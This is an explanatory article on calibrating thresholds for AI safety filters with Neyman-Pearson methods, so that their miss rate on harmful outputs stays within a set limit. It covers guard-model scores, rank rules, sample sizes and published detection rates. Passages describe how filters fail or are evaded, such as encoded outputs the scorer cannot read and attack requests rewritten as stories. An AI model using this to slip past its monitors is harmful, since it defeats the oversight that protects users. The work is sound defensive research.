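# Guaranteeing a maximum miss rate for AI safety filters with Neyman-Pearson thresholds

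## Safety filters, their two errors and the Neyman-Pearson problem

A safety filter checks an AI system's output and blocks what it classifies as harmful. Companies that run large language models (LLMs, the systems behind chatbots) add filters because a model's own training does not stop every dangerous answer, and some users work hard to get one. Filters also let some harmful outputs through, and they block some harmless ones. Tightening a filter to catch more harmful text means blocking more harmless text.

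The Neyman-Pearson approach, which began in the 1930s as a theory of statistical tests, treats these two mistakes unequally. The operator first sets the largest share of harmful outputs that a filter may miss. Among the filters that meet this limit, the operator then seeks the one that blocks the fewest harmless outputs.

### From a score to a decision

A filter has two parts, a scoring model and a threshold. The scoring model is often itself a language model, a "guard model" that its developers have trained on examples labelled safe or unsafe. Ding, Li and colleagues (2026), in *FlexGuard*, describe a common way to get a number out of one. The guard model answers with the word "safe" or the word "unsafe", and before answering it computes a raw value (a logit) for each word. Call these values $z_{\text{safe}}$ and $z_{\text{unsafe}}$. The score of an output $x$ is then

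$$s(x) = \frac{e^{z_{\text{unsafe}}(x)}}{e^{z_{\text{unsafe}}(x)} + e^{z_{\text{safe}}(x)}},$$

a number between 0 and 1. The filter blocks $x$ when $s(x) \ge t$, where $t$ is the threshold, so a lower $t$ makes a stricter filter. The score need not be an honest probability. As Tong, Feng and Li (2016), in *Neyman-Pearson (NP) Classification Algorithms and NP Receiver Operating Characteristics (NP-ROC)*, point out, any number will do so long as a higher one indicates a likelier member of the class in question.

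Two probabilities describe how such a filter errs:

$$\text{miss rate} = P(s(X) < t \mid X \text{ harmful}), \qquad \text{false alarm rate} = P(s(X) \ge t \mid X \text{ harmless}).$$

Suppose the scores of harmless outputs follow a bell curve centred on 0 and those of harmful outputs a bell curve centred on 2, each with a standard deviation of 1. A threshold of 1 gives a miss rate and a false alarm rate of 16% each. To reduce the miss rate to 5%, the operator has to lower the threshold to 0.36, which raises the false alarm rate to 36%. A miss rate of 1% requires a threshold of −0.33, at which the filter blocks 63% of harmless outputs. Improving both rates at once requires a scoring model that separates the two curves more.

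Current models differ widely in how they trade off false alarms against misses. In *Safety-Flag*, Hu (2026) asked a range of models to classify about 1,400 items from seven safety benchmarks, roughly half of them harmful. Llama-3.1-8B wrongly flagged 85% of the benign items and missed 8% of the harmful ones, while OLMo-2-7B wrongly flagged 10% and missed 54%. Purpose-built guard models raised fewer false alarms than the average general-purpose model, but Llama Guard 3 missed 34.5% of harmful items and ShieldGemma, whose policy covers only four types of harm, missed 50.2%.

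Those are verdicts at the models' default settings, and an operator can often do better by moving the threshold. How much this helps depends on the score. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026) examined a guard model that reasons in writing before its verdict and found that 99.8% of its scores were 0 or 1, so moving the threshold between them changes almost no verdicts. When false alarms were limited to 1%, the guard kept only about a tenth of its ability to catch harmful content.

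Deployed filters can also chain several models. Anthropic's *Next generation constitutional classifiers* describes such a system for the company's chatbot, Claude. A probe that takes little compute screens all traffic using the model's internal activations and passes suspicious exchanges to a stronger classifier. The two error rates apply to the chain's final decision.

### Miss rate, harmful outputs delivered, and false acceptance rate

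Take a service that produces 10 million outputs a day, of which 1 in 10,000 is harmful, and a filter with a 1% miss rate and a 0.1% false alarm rate. On an average day:

| | Passed | Blocked | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 10 | 990 | 1,000 |
| Harmless | 9,989,001 | 9,999 | 9,999,000 |

Users receive 10 harmful outputs a day. These 10 are among the day's 1,000 harmful outputs, so the miss rate is 1 in 100. They are also among the 9,989,011 outputs the filter passed, so the false acceptance rate, which some papers define as the harmful share of passed outputs, is close to 1 in a million.

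The false acceptance rate, the harmful share of passed outputs, is the rate most likely to mislead. With the filter off, it rises only to 1 in 10,000, which still sounds small even though the miss rate is 100%. This operator could therefore promise to keep it below 0.1% without filtering anything. Methods that cap the false acceptance rate give a different guarantee from those that cap the miss rate. The miss rate also stays the same when only the volume of traffic changes. If ten times as many harmful outputs of the same kind arrive, the filter still misses 1% of them, but users receive about 100.

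### The problem and the lemma

The Neyman-Pearson problem asks for the filter that solves

$$\text{minimise the false alarm rate} \quad \text{subject to} \quad \text{miss rate} \le \alpha,$$

where α is the largest miss rate the operator will accept.

The Neyman-Pearson problem comes from hypothesis testing. In *On the Problem of the most Efficient Tests of Statistical Hypotheses* (1933), Neyman and Pearson looked for a "rule of behaviour" that would seldom be wrong in the long run, rather than a way to learn whether any one hypothesis is true. A test can reject a true hypothesis or accept a false one. They wrote that which mistake matters more depends on the consequences, as when a court considers whether it is worse to convict an innocent man or acquit a guilty one, and that mathematics could only show how to control the risks. Their method fixes the chance of wrongly rejecting the hypothesis,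 then minimizes the chance of wrongly accepting it. For a safety filter, the hypothesis is "this output is harmful", and letting the output through amounts to rejecting it.

The Neyman-Pearson lemma gives the solution when both classes are fully known. Write $p_{\text{harm}}(x)$ for the probability density of output $x$ among harmful outputs and $p_{\text{safe}}(x)$ for its density among harmless ones. The best filter blocks $x$ when

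$$\frac{p_{\text{harm}}(x)}{p_{\text{safe}}(x)} \ge c_\alpha,$$

with the constant $c_\alpha$ chosen so that exactly a share α of harmful outputs falls below it. In words: block what is relatively more typical of harmful outputs than of harmless ones, and put the cut-off where the miss rate reaches its limit. (If many outputs sit exactly on the cut-off, the full version of the lemma breaks the tie at random to hit α.)

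The proof compares the ratio filter with any rival that lets through the same share of harmful outputs. Because the shares are equal, the outputs that only the ratio filter passes and those that only the rival passes have the same total harmful probability. The outputs that only the ratio filter passes all have ratios below $c_\alpha$, so each unit of harmful probability among them comes with more than $1/c_\alpha$ units of harmless probability. Among those that only the rival passes, each unit comes with at most $1/c_\alpha$. The ratio filter therefore passes at least as much harmless text as the rival, and so raises no more false alarms.

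Only the order in which the ratio ranks outputs matters here, so a scoring model that ranks them in the same order yields the same filter, whatever scores it assigns. With the two bell curves above, the ratio is $e^{2s-2}$, which rises with the score $s$, so a threshold on the score is already optimal. A model that ranks outputs badly can still meet the limit on misses, but it raises more false alarms than one that ranks them well.

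Nobody knows the two densities for real text, so the problem has to be solved from labelled examples. Theoretical work on this began with Cannon, Howse, Hush and Scovel in 2002, and Scott and Nowak (2005) sharpened their bounds in *A Neyman–Pearson Approach to Statistical Learning*. These early methods allowed the capped error to exceed α slightly. Cannon and colleagues showed that it stayed below α plus a small tolerance. Rigollet and Tong (2011), in *Neyman-Pearson classification, convexity and stochastic constraints*, kept a smoothed version of the error within α itself by imposing a stricter limit on the sample. Tong (2013), in *A Plug-in Approach to Neyman-Pearson Classification*, returned to the lemma, estimated both densities from data and put a threshold on the estimated ratio. Such density estimates are poor when there are many input features. Tong, Feng and Li later developed a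 method that works with any scoring model and guarantees the limit through the choice of threshold alone.

### Why total error and costs do not bound the miss rate

Most classifiers aim at the lowest total error. If π is the share of outputs that are harmful,

$$\text{total error} = \pi \cdot \text{miss rate} + (1-\pi) \cdot \text{false alarm rate}.$$

When harm is rare, the first term has little effect on the total error. On the service above, the filter with a 1% miss rate makes about 10,000 mistakes a day, nearly all of them false alarms. Blocking nothing would make 1,000 mistakes, so by total error, having no filter is ten times better. Tong gives a medical example in which one tumour in a thousand is malignant. A detector that misses half of the malignant tumours and raises an alarm for 1% of the benign ones has a total error of about 1%.

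The obvious repair is to charge more for a miss. Cost-sensitive learning minimises the same sum with each miss counted λ times, and so blocks an output once its probability of being harmful reaches 1/(1 + λ). In terms of the density ratio, the cut-off becomes $(1-\pi)/(\pi\lambda)$. Total error is the case λ = 1. So all these objectives put a threshold on the same ratio and differ only in where they put it. For the two bell curves, with 1 output in 10,000 harmful:

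| Objective | Threshold on the score | Miss rate | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest total error | 5.61 | 99.98% | under 0.001% |
| A miss costs 100 false alarms | 3.30 | 90% | 0.05% |
| A miss costs 1,000 false alarms | 2.15 | 56% | 1.6% |
| Miss rate at most 1% | −0.33 | 1% | 63% |

Counting a miss as much as 1,000 false alarms still lets more than half the harmful content through. To get a 1% miss rate this way, the operator would have to count a miss as much as about 142,000 false alarms, and would need both densities and π to calculate that figure. Hu found the same effect with real models. When at most 5% of content is harmful and both errors count equally, OLMo-2-7B has the lowest expected loss, even though it misses 54% of harmful content. At Hu's error rates, with 1 item in 10,000 harmful, a miss would have to count as much as more than 1,900 false alarms before Qwen2.5-32B,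 which misses 9%, had a lower expected loss than OLMo.

An operator who knows what a miss and a false alarm cost should minimise cost, and a cap on misses always implies a ratio between the two costs. If 142,000 to 1 looks absurd for the harm in question, α is too strict. But Scott and Nowak observed that people often find it hard to name these costs objectively, and that minimising cost also requires the true share of each class, which training data seldom reflect. Safety benchmarks, for example, often contain equal numbers of each class. *Intentional Control of Type I Error over Unconscious Data Distortion* (Xia, Zhao and colleagues, 2018) proves a corresponding result for text. If censorship removes some posts of one class at random, the filter with the lowest total error changes, but the Neyman-Pearson filter stays the same.

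They then tried it on Chinese microblog posts about strikes, where the error to avoid was discarding a post about a real strike. Five ordinary methods discarded between 67% and 100% of such posts. The Neyman-Pearson versions, with a limit of 20%, discarded between 15% and 20%. When the underlying score is weak, limiting misses can cause many false alarms, as happened with a medical dataset. Zhao, Feng and colleagues (2016), in *Neyman-Pearson Classification under High-Dimensional Settings*, sorted neuroblastoma patients into high and low risk from gene activity. Three ordinary methods missed 30% to 53% of the high-risk patients and wrongly flagged 9% to 16% of the low-risk ones. The Neyman-Pearson classifier, with a limit of 5%, missed 4% on average but wrongly flagged 76%. The training data included only 41 high-risk patients.

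### Which error gets the cap, and what papers call it

From here on, harmful outputs are the protected class, α limits the miss rate, and a higher score means an output is more likely to be harmful. Conventions vary across papers. Scott and Nowak cap the false alarm rate and call a false alarm the type I error, and they warn in a footnote that they have swapped the class numbers used by Cannon and colleagues. Tong and colleagues use "type I" for whichever error matters more and label the protected class 0, so if harmful is class 0, the type I error is the miss rate. They also note that "false positive rate" is another name for type I error, whereas most safety papers treat harmful as the positive class and call the miss rate the *false negative* rate. Readers therefore need to know which class a paper protects to interpret its error rates.

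Deployed filters may cap the refusal rate instead of the miss rate. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, the technical paper on Anthropic's filter, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) set thresholds in their experiments so that the filter refused 0.1% of the conversations in WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. The final system flagged 0.05% of production traffic, compared with 0.38% for its predecessor. Capping refusals is the Neyman-Pearson problem with the two errors exchanged, since the operator limits the refusal rate and accepts the miss rate that results. This approach is appealing because operators can count refusals in ordinary traffic, which is nearly all harmless, but need outputs known to be harmful to count misses.

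### Bounding a miss rate nobody can observe

The true miss rate is the probability that the filter passes a harmful output, taken over all the harmful outputs the system might produce in use. The operator cannot measure it from live traffic, because missed outputs raise no alarm. Instead, the operator has to collect harmful examples, run the filter on them and estimate the true miss rate from that sample.

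Test samples of ordinary size leave a filter's true miss rate uncertain. *BELLS-O* (2026) tested guard models by category of harm, using 100 harmful examples per category. Qwen3Guard in its strict setting caught every example concerning chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, but the 95% interval for its detection rate ran from 96% to 100%, so the result is compatible with a true miss rate of nearly 4%.

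Choosing the threshold on a sample adds a further problem, because the true error can exceed the limit even when the sample error does not. Tong and colleagues drew 1,000 simulated datasets from the same two bell curves as above and, in each, picked the threshold that just kept the protected error within 5% on that dataset. The true error was below 5% in only about half of the cases. Guardrail studies do not always use separate data to choose and evaluate thresholds. *Jev as an LLM Safety Guardrail* (2026) optimised its thresholds on its own evaluation data and therefore describes those results as exploratory, though it also includes a separate held-out test.

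The remedy starts with a calibration set: labelled examples that the operator keeps out of the scoring model's training and uses only to set or certify the threshold. Even so, no method can promise that the miss rate is below α with certainty, since an unlucky draw of examples can mislead any method. As Scott and Nowak put it, bounds learned from data can hold only with high probability or on average. The high-probability form needs one more number, δ, the accepted chance of a bad draw:

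$$P(\text{true miss rate} > \alpha) \le \delta.$$

The probability here is over possible calibration sets, not the filter's future outputs. Suppose many teams each collect their own calibration set and set a threshold by the same valid method, with α = 1% and δ = 5%. In the long run, at most one team in twenty will have a filter that misses more than 1% of harmful outputs, and those teams cannot tell this from their calibration sets. The average guarantee is weaker because it requires only that the miss rate, averaged over all the teams, is at most α.

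## Setting the threshold from held-out harmful examples

To keep the true miss rate within α with high probability, the operator has to set the threshold below the highest value at which the filter misses no more than a share α of the harmful examples in the calibration set. That value is about right on average, so it is too high roughly as often as it is too low. The operator can use the binomial distribution to calculate how much lower the threshold should be.

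### Why matching the observed miss rate fails

In the simulation by Tong and colleagues mentioned earlier, setting the threshold so that the observed error matched the 5% limit kept the true error below 5% only about half the time, even though each dataset held about 500 protected examples. They also tried five-fold cross-validation, a common way to get steadier error estimates, and it too succeeded only about half the time. This method divides the protected examples into five parts, measures the error on each part and averages the results. Because the simulation had no scoring model to train, the average over five equal parts was just the error on the whole set, so cross-validation picked practically the same threshold.

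Measuring the error on fresh data did not solve the problem either. Tong and colleagues built candidate classifiers on one dataset, measured their errors on a second, and chose the one whose measured error came closest to 5% without exceeding it. About 30% of the classifiers chosen this way had a true error above 5%.

According to Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) in *Tensor Neyman-Pearson Classification*, any estimate of the correct threshold is off by a random amount, and roughly half of these errors fall on the unsafe side. More data makes the errors smaller but leaves them about as likely to be unsafe. If an operator set the threshold so that the filter missed 5% of 100,000 held-out harmful examples, the true miss rate would still exceed a 5% limit about half the time, though typically by less than a tenth of a percentage point.

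Using a model's default cut-off can be worse. Liu and colleagues worked with neural networks that classify molecules, for instance as toxic or benign. Without a calibrated threshold, the networks could exceed the limit on the protected error in 70% to 90% of repeated experiments, even when overall accuracy was high.

### The umbrella algorithm

Tong and colleagues call their remedy an "umbrella algorithm" because it covers any classification method that produces a score. Earlier methods with a similar guarantee needed large samples, or relied on general inequalities that made the threshold stricter than necessary. The umbrella algorithm computes the relevant probability exactly. For a safety filter it runs as follows:

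1. Split the harmful examples at random into two halves.
2. Train the scoring model on one half, together with all the harmless examples.
3. Score the other half. These n examples are the calibration set.
4. Sort their scores from lowest to highest, $s_{(1)} \le s_{(2)} \le \dots \le s_{(n)}$.
5. Find the largest whole number r for which
$$P(\text{Binomial}(n, \alpha) \le r - 1) \le \delta,$$
where Binomial(n, α) is the number of heads in n tosses of a coin that lands heads with probability α.
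6. Set the threshold at $s_{(r)}$, the r-th smallest score, and block every output that scores at or above it.

An operator who uses a ready-made guard model starts at step 3, with harmful examples that were not used to train or tune it. If no r satisfies the condition in step 5, the calibration set is too small for the chosen α and δ. Tong and colleagues assign low scores to the protected class, so the r-th smallest score here corresponds to the (n + 1 − r)-th smallest in their paper.

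The rank r depends only on n, α and δ, so the operator can calculate it before scoring any examples. Because r is the largest rank that meets the condition, it gives the highest threshold, and hence the fewest false alarms, of any fixed rank with the same guarantee for that scoring model. The rule does not guarantee performance close to that of the best filter in the Neyman-Pearson lemma, and Tong and colleagues point out that no such guarantee is possible without assumptions about how the data are distributed.

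The method extends to more than two classes. The software package described in *HNPclassifier* (2026) takes the classes in order of severity and sets the thresholds one at a time, each from its own held-out examples. A filter could use this to separate severe, moderate and harmless outputs while limiting how often it rates a severe output too low.

### Why the rule works

The proof replaces each score with a percentile, so the rest of the argument does not depend on the scoring model. We assume for now that no two outputs receive the same score.

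The scoring model is already fixed, and the operator did not use the calibration examples to build it, so the scores of these examples are n independent draws from the distribution of scores that future harmful outputs will have. Let F(s) be the share of all harmful outputs that score below s, and let $U_i = F(s_i)$ be the percentile of calibration example i. Exactly 5% of harmful outputs have a percentile below 0.05, 20% have one below 0.20, and so on. The percentiles $U_i$ are therefore independent and uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, however good or bad the scoring model is.

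A filter with its threshold at $s_{(r)}$ misses the harmful outputs that score below $s_{(r)}$. Their share of all harmful outputs is $F(s_{(r)}) = U_{(r)}$, the r-th smallest of the n percentiles. The true miss rate therefore has the same distribution as the r-th smallest of n random numbers drawn uniformly between 0 and 1.

For this number to exceed α, at most r − 1 of the n percentiles can lie at or below α. Each percentile lies there with probability α, independently of the others, so their count follows the binomial distribution:

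$$P(\text{true miss rate} > \alpha) = P(\text{Binomial}(n,\alpha) \le r-1) = \sum_{j=0}^{r-1} \binom{n}{j}\alpha^j(1-\alpha)^{n-j}.$$

Step 5 of the algorithm keeps this probability at or below δ, which completes the proof.

The same reasoning gives the whole distribution of the true miss rate. For the r-th smallest percentile to equal u, r − 1 percentiles must lie below u, one at u and n − r above it. The density of the miss rate is therefore

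$$\frac{n!}{(r-1)!\,(n-r)!}\,u^{r-1}(1-u)^{n-r},$$

which statisticians know as the Beta(r, n + 1 − r) distribution. Its mean is r/(n + 1). Ramos, Graziadei and Cabezas (2026), in *Conformal Prediction via Transported Beta Laws*, state the result for conformal prediction, a family of methods that use held-out scores to attach error guarantees to a model's predictions. In *Conformal Prediction for Distribution-to-Distribution Regression* (2026) the proof takes the same route through evenly spread random numbers.

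*Distribution-Free Finite-Sample Guarantees and Split Conformal Prediction* (Hulsman, 2022) traces the mathematics to a 1941 paper by Samuel Wilks on "tolerance" intervals, which contain at least a stated share of a population with a stated probability. Wilks showed that the share of a continuous population between two order statistics has a distribution that depends on their ranks and not on the population. Hulsman derives the same binomial rule for conformal prediction.

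### An example with 1,000 held-out examples

Suppose the operator has 1,000 held-out harmful examples and sets α = δ = 5%. On average 50 of them fall among the lowest-scoring 5% of all harmful outputs, with a standard deviation of about 7. The binomial probabilities around the cut-off are

$$P(\text{Binomial}(1000, 0.05) \le 38) = 0.043, \qquad P(\text{Binomial}(1000, 0.05) \le 39) = 0.060.$$

Only the first is within 5%, so r − 1 = 38 and r = 39. The operator sets the threshold at the 39th smallest score, so the filter misses 38 of the 1,000 calibration examples, an observed miss rate of 3.8%.

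Setting the observed miss rate to 5% would put the threshold at the 51st smallest score instead. The table compares these ranks and two in between. Its last column uses the two bell curves from the previous section.

| Threshold at rank | Chance that the true miss rate exceeds 5% | Average true miss rate | False alarm rate at that average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 39 | 4.3% | 3.9% | 41% |
| 40 | 6.0% | 4.0% | 40% |
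| 45 | 21% | 4.5% | 38% |
| 51 | 54% | 5.1% | 36% |

Moving the threshold down 12 ranks reduces the chance of exceeding the miss rate limit from 54% to 4.3% and raises the false alarm rate by about 5 percentage points. The chance is 4.3% rather than the permitted 5% because the threshold can only move by whole ranks.

### What a weak scoring model costs

The proof does not depend on the scoring model, so the guarantee holds even if the model is bad. But a bad model raises the false alarm rate, because the threshold has to be low enough to catch harmful outputs that the model ranks among harmless ones.

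Tong and colleagues tested this with six scoring methods, from logistic regression to random forests, on data from two simulated models. They drew 1,000 datasets from each model, with roughly 250 protected examples held out in each dataset. For n = 250 and α = δ = 5%, the rule gives r = 7, so the protected error should average 7/251, or 2.8%, and the true error should exceed the limit in 3.1% of datasets. All six methods had an average protected error between 2.78% and 2.82%, and they exceeded the limit in 2.0% to 3.6% of datasets. The other error, which corresponds to false alarms, varied far more, from 33% to 45% on data from the first model and from 19% to 34% on the second.

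They found a similar pattern in real gene data from 498 neuroblastoma samples, 176 of them from high-risk patients. With α = δ = 10%, they randomly split the patients into training and test groups 1,000 times and compared three ways of setting the threshold: minimising total error, matching a 10% miss rate on the training data, and using the umbrella algorithm.

| Scoring method | Threshold | Miss rate on test patients | Runs with over 10% missed | False alarm rate |
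|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penalised logistic regression | Lowest total error | 9.4% | 42% | 3.8% |
| | Matched on training data | 20.5% | 94% | 1.3% |
| | Umbrella algorithm | 4.5% | 7% | 6.5% |
| Random forest | Lowest total error | 12.5% | 66% | 5.7% |
| | Matched on training data | 53.2% | 100% | 0.3% |
| | Umbrella algorithm | 5.1% | 11% | 12.9% |
| Naive Bayes | Lowest total error | 10.6% | 54% | 14.4% |
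| | Matched on training data | 10.9% | 57% | 18.3% |
| | Umbrella algorithm | 1.9% | 4% | 76.3% |

The random forest's miss rate of 11% is slightly over the permitted 10%, but each test group held only about 44 high-risk patients, so the measured rate can exceed 10% even when the true rate does not. Naive Bayes stayed within the limit but flagged three quarters of the low-risk patients.

The quality of the training data also has no effect on the guarantee. Tong, Xia and colleagues (2020), in *Neyman-Pearson classification*, note that the rule requires no minimum training sample size, because that size affects only the unprotected error. Hulsman adds that the training data need not come from the same distribution as the calibration data. A developer can therefore train a guard model on synthetic text and still get a valid threshold, provided the calibration examples are real.

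### Tied scores

Some scoring models give many outputs the same score. The guarantee still holds as long as the filter blocks outputs whose score equals the threshold.

To see why, let q be the highest threshold with a true miss rate of at most α. A harmful output scores at or below q with probability at least α, since otherwise q could be higher. The chosen threshold $s_{(r)}$ has a miss rate above α only if it lies above q, which requires that at most r − 1 calibration scores lie at or below q. Each score does so with probability at least α, so the chance of exceeding the limit is at most P(Binomial(n, α) ≤ r − 1). Tied scores can only make the filter stricter than planned. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) contains the corresponding theorem for any scoring model trained beforehand, in which the Beta distribution bounds the error when there are ties instead of describing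 it exactly.

A filter that blocks only scores above the threshold loses the guarantee on its miss rate. Suppose 97% of harmful outputs get the top score of 1, and the threshold is the 39th smallest of 1,000 calibration scores. The threshold will then usually be 1, and the filter will block nothing.

Even with the right convention, ties can make a filter useless. The reasoning guard in the previous section scored 99.8% of items either 0 or 1. If such a guard gives 10% of harmful outputs a score of 0, about 100 of 1,000 calibration examples score 0, so the threshold, which is the 39th smallest score, is also 0. The filter then blocks every output, with a miss rate of zero and a false alarm rate of 100%. Something similar probably happened to naive Bayes on the neuroblastoma data. That method tends to produce scores very close to 0 or 1 when given 43,827 gene measurements, and its results varied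 so much between runs that it seems to have flagged everyone in most of them.

Operators can break ties by adding a tiny random number to each score, both in calibration and in use. For the guard that gives 0 to a tenth of harmful outputs, the threshold would then fall among the outputs that score 0, and the filter would pass about 39% of them. The guarantee still holds, but which of these outputs pass is random.

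### Repeated splits

The umbrella algorithm splits the harmful examples at random, and a different split would give a different scoring model and threshold. To reduce the effect of this randomness, Tong and colleagues let the user repeat the split M times. Each split produces a filter, and the majority vote of the M filters determines the final classification.

In the simulation with six scoring methods, voting across splits made the results steadier. The protected error exceeded 5% in 2.0% to 3.6% of datasets with one split, depending on the method and the data, and in at most 0.5% with 15 splits. The average false alarm rate hardly changed. For logistic regression on data from the first model, it went from 33.4% to 33.35%, while its standard deviation across datasets fell from 5.2 to 3.8 percentage points. Most of the improvement came with the first five splits.

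The proof, however, covers only a single split, and a majority vote of several filters can miss more harmful outputs than any one of them does. For example, if each pair of three filters misses a separate 2.5% of harmful outputs that the third catches, each filter misses 5%, but the majority vote misses all three groups, or 7.5%.

*Merging uncertainty sets via majority vote* (Gasparin and Ramdas, 2024) gives a general argument that, applied to filters, limits the miss rate of a majority vote. If each of M filters misses at most a share α of harmful outputs, a harmful output gets on average at most αM votes to let it through. The vote goes wrong only when at least M/2 filters vote to let a harmful output through, which can happen for at most a share 2α of harmful outputs. No better general bound exists for large M. For 15 filters with α = 5%, the bound is 9.4%. Gasparin and Ramdas expect the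 error to be closer to α than to 2α when the filters come from repeated random splits of the same data, and the simulation results are consistent with this.

To prove a guarantee for the vote, an operator can run each split with α/2 in place of α and δ/M in place of δ, so that all M filters meet their limit at once with probability at least 1 − δ. With 15 splits and 1,000 held-out examples in each, this lowers the rank from 39 to 13 and raises the false alarm rate on the two bell curves from 41% to about 59%. Voting also requires training and running M scoring models. For a filter built on a large guard model, a single split takes less compute and has the full guarantee.

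### The assumptions

The guarantee does not depend on the shape of the score distribution or on how much of the traffic is harmful. It does need three things:

- **The calibration examples are independent draws from one distribution, and future harmful outputs come from the same distribution.** Tong and colleagues name this as a limitation of their algorithm. Near-copies violate it, as when a test set contains many rewordings of the same attack. Ramos and colleagues analyse the extreme case, in which every cluster consists of identical scores, and find that only the number of clusters counts. If the 1,000 examples above were 100 attacks in 10 versions each, the 39th smallest score would be the 4th smallest of 100 independent ones. The chance of a true miss rate above 5% would then be 26%, not 4.3%.
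- **The labels are correct.** Harmless outputs mislabelled as harmful tend to have low scores. They pull the threshold down and add false alarms. *Asymmetric error control under imperfect supervision* (2021) covers a setting in which label errors make the umbrella algorithm too strict in this way, and offers a corrected rank. The opposite mistake is more dangerous. If labellers overlook the same subtle harmful outputs that the scoring model scores low, those outputs never enter the calibration set, and the threshold ends up too high.
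- **The scoring model was fixed before anyone used the calibration examples.** A model that has trained on an example usually gives it a more accurate score than it would give a new one. The random forest in the neuroblastoma study shows how far this can go: with a threshold that matched a 10% miss rate on its own training data, it missed 53% of high-risk patients in the test group. The rule also excludes less obvious uses, such as adjusting a guard model's prompt until it catches more of the calibration examples. Near-copies cause trouble here as well, because a random split can put one version of an attack in the training half and another in the calibration set.

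## How many held-out harmful examples are needed, and what too few cost

The rank rule has no solution when the calibration set is too small. The strictest threshold it can choose is the lowest score in the set, at which the filter misses none of the calibration examples. With few examples, catching them all is weak evidence of a low miss rate, because a filter that misses 5% of harmful outputs still has about a 60% chance of catching ten out of ten.

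### The smallest usable calibration set

When the threshold is the lowest score, r = 1 and the binomial sum has a single term. The true miss rate exceeds α only if none of the n examples falls among the lowest-scoring share α of harmful outputs, and the probability of that is

$$P(\text{true miss rate} > \alpha) = (1-\alpha)^n.$$

This has to be at most δ. Taking logarithms, which are negative on both sides and so reverse the inequality, gives

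$$n \ge \frac{\log \delta}{\log(1-\alpha)}.$$

The first column of figures below shows this minimum for δ = 5%. The other two show how many examples the operator needs to keep the guarantee if the filter misses one or five of them.

| α | No calibration misses | One miss | Five misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 46 | 103 |
| 5% | 59 | 93 | 208 |
| 1% | 299 | 473 | 1,049 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,742 | 10,511 |

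For small α, the minimum number of examples is close to ln(1/δ)/α, or about 3/α when δ = 5%. A limit ten times stricter therefore needs ten times as many examples. Raising the confidence requires far fewer additional examples. At α = 1%, lowering δ from 5% to 1% raises the minimum from 299 to 459, and lowering it to 0.1% raises it to 688.

The preprint by Tong and colleagues swaps two minimum sample sizes. It lists 45 for α = 10% and δ = 5%, and 29 for α = 5% and δ = 10%, but the formula gives 29 for the first pair and 45 for the second.

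No rule for setting the threshold can work with fewer examples than the minimum without assuming something about how the scores are distributed. For example, a rule might set a threshold of 0.4 when all n calibration examples score 0.9. If slightly more than a share α of harmful outputs score 0.3 and the rest score 0.9, a calibration set smaller than the minimum has a more than δ chance of containing only 0.9s. The filter then misses every output that scores 0.3, so its miss rate exceeds α. The same argument applies to any other threshold, unless it blocks everything.

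Using exactly the minimum number of examples is risky because the lowest-scoring one alone sets the threshold. If that example is a harmless text mislabelled as harmful, its score can be so low that the filter blocks nearly all traffic. Allowing one miss among the held-out examples raises the threshold to the second-lowest score, but requires 34 more examples at α = 5% and 174 more at α = 1%.

Examples beyond one entry in the table tend to raise the false alarm rate until there are enough to reach the next entry. At α = 5%, an operator with 92 examples must still use the lowest score as the threshold, just like one with 59, and the lowest of 92 scores tends to be lower than the lowest of 59. On the two bell curves from the first section (harmless scores centred on 0, harmful ones on 2), the false alarm rate at the average miss rate is 55% with 59 examples, 62% with 92, and 51% with 93. The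 operator with 92 would do better to calibrate on 59 of them, picked at random before anyone looks at the scores, and train the scoring model on the other 33.

The minimum number of held-out examples can exceed the number available. In a 2020 paper on small samples, Tong and colleagues describe a lung cancer dataset with 12,533 gene measurements for each of 181 patients, only 31 of whom have mesothelioma. Limiting missed mesotheliomas to 5% with 95% confidence takes 59 held-out mesothelioma cases, almost twice as many as the dataset contains. Tong and colleagues avoid this requirement by assuming that the measurements in both classes follow multidimensional bell curves with the same spread. They can then calculate the threshold from estimated averages and spreads instead of setting it at an individual score, so the minimum no longer applies.

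The operator can need far fewer examples if harmful scores really follow a bell curve: 20 are enough for α = δ = 5%, with the threshold set 2.4 sample standard deviations below their average. But the assumption concerns the lowest-scoring few percent of harmful outputs, about which 20 examples give the least information. Suppose that 8% of harmful outputs are in a code the scoring model cannot read, so they score far below everything else. A sample of 20 contains no coded output 19% of the time. The threshold is then near −0.4 on the two bell curves, and the filter passes all the coded outputs. The operator believes the chance of a miss rate above 5% is one in twenty, but it is closer to one in five. Needing fewer examples does not seem worth this added risk for a filter that people are actively trying to evade.

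### Reading a published detection rate

Outsiders who read a company's test results face a filter whose threshold is already fixed. They know that it missed x of n harmful test cases and want to know how high its true miss rate could be. The same arithmetic answers this. The Clopper-Pearson upper bound is the value u that solves

$$P(\text{Binomial}(n,u) \le x) = \delta.$$

If the true miss rate were above u, the probability of x or fewer misses would be below δ. With no misses, the equation reduces to $u = 1-\delta^{1/n}$, and setting u = α and solving for n gives back the minimum calibration size. More generally, the umbrella algorithm picks the largest r for which the upper bound for r − 1 misses is at most α. In the earlier example with 1,000 held-out outputs, the bound is just under 5% for 38 misses and just over 5% for 39.

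Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026), in *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, apply the bound to a related quantity, the probability that a language model gives a harmful answer to one particular prompt. They sample many answers to the prompt and count the harmful ones. Their two-sided interval puts half of the error probability on each side, so its upper end is higher than the one-sided bound. For no misses in 299 cases, it is 1.2% instead of 1.0%. (They also write α for what is δ here.) They look for a better method because the lower end of the interval is zero whenever the sample contains no harmful answer, which happened in one of their two examples. This is a problem for proving that a model is unsafe, but not for limiting misses, which requires only the upper end.

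Google DeepMind's *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels et al., 2026) reports miss rates and test-set sizes for filters that detect requests for help with cyberattacks. These filters screen users' prompts rather than the model's outputs, but the arithmetic is the same. For one test set, a language model rewrote known attack requests as stories that contained the request, and an automated check confirmed that the answers were still harmful. Gemini 2.5 Flash, acting as the filter, missed 89 of these 431 attacks (20.65%). At δ = 5%, the upper bound on its miss rate is 24%. That is about three and a half percentage points above the measured rate, so the bound is high mainly because the filter misses many attacks, not because the test set is too small.

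One of their probes, which are small classifiers that read Gemini's internal activations, had the lowest miss rate on the same attacks. It missed 17 of 431, or 3.9%, with an upper bound of 5.9%. It also flagged 44% of very long but harmless coding prompts.

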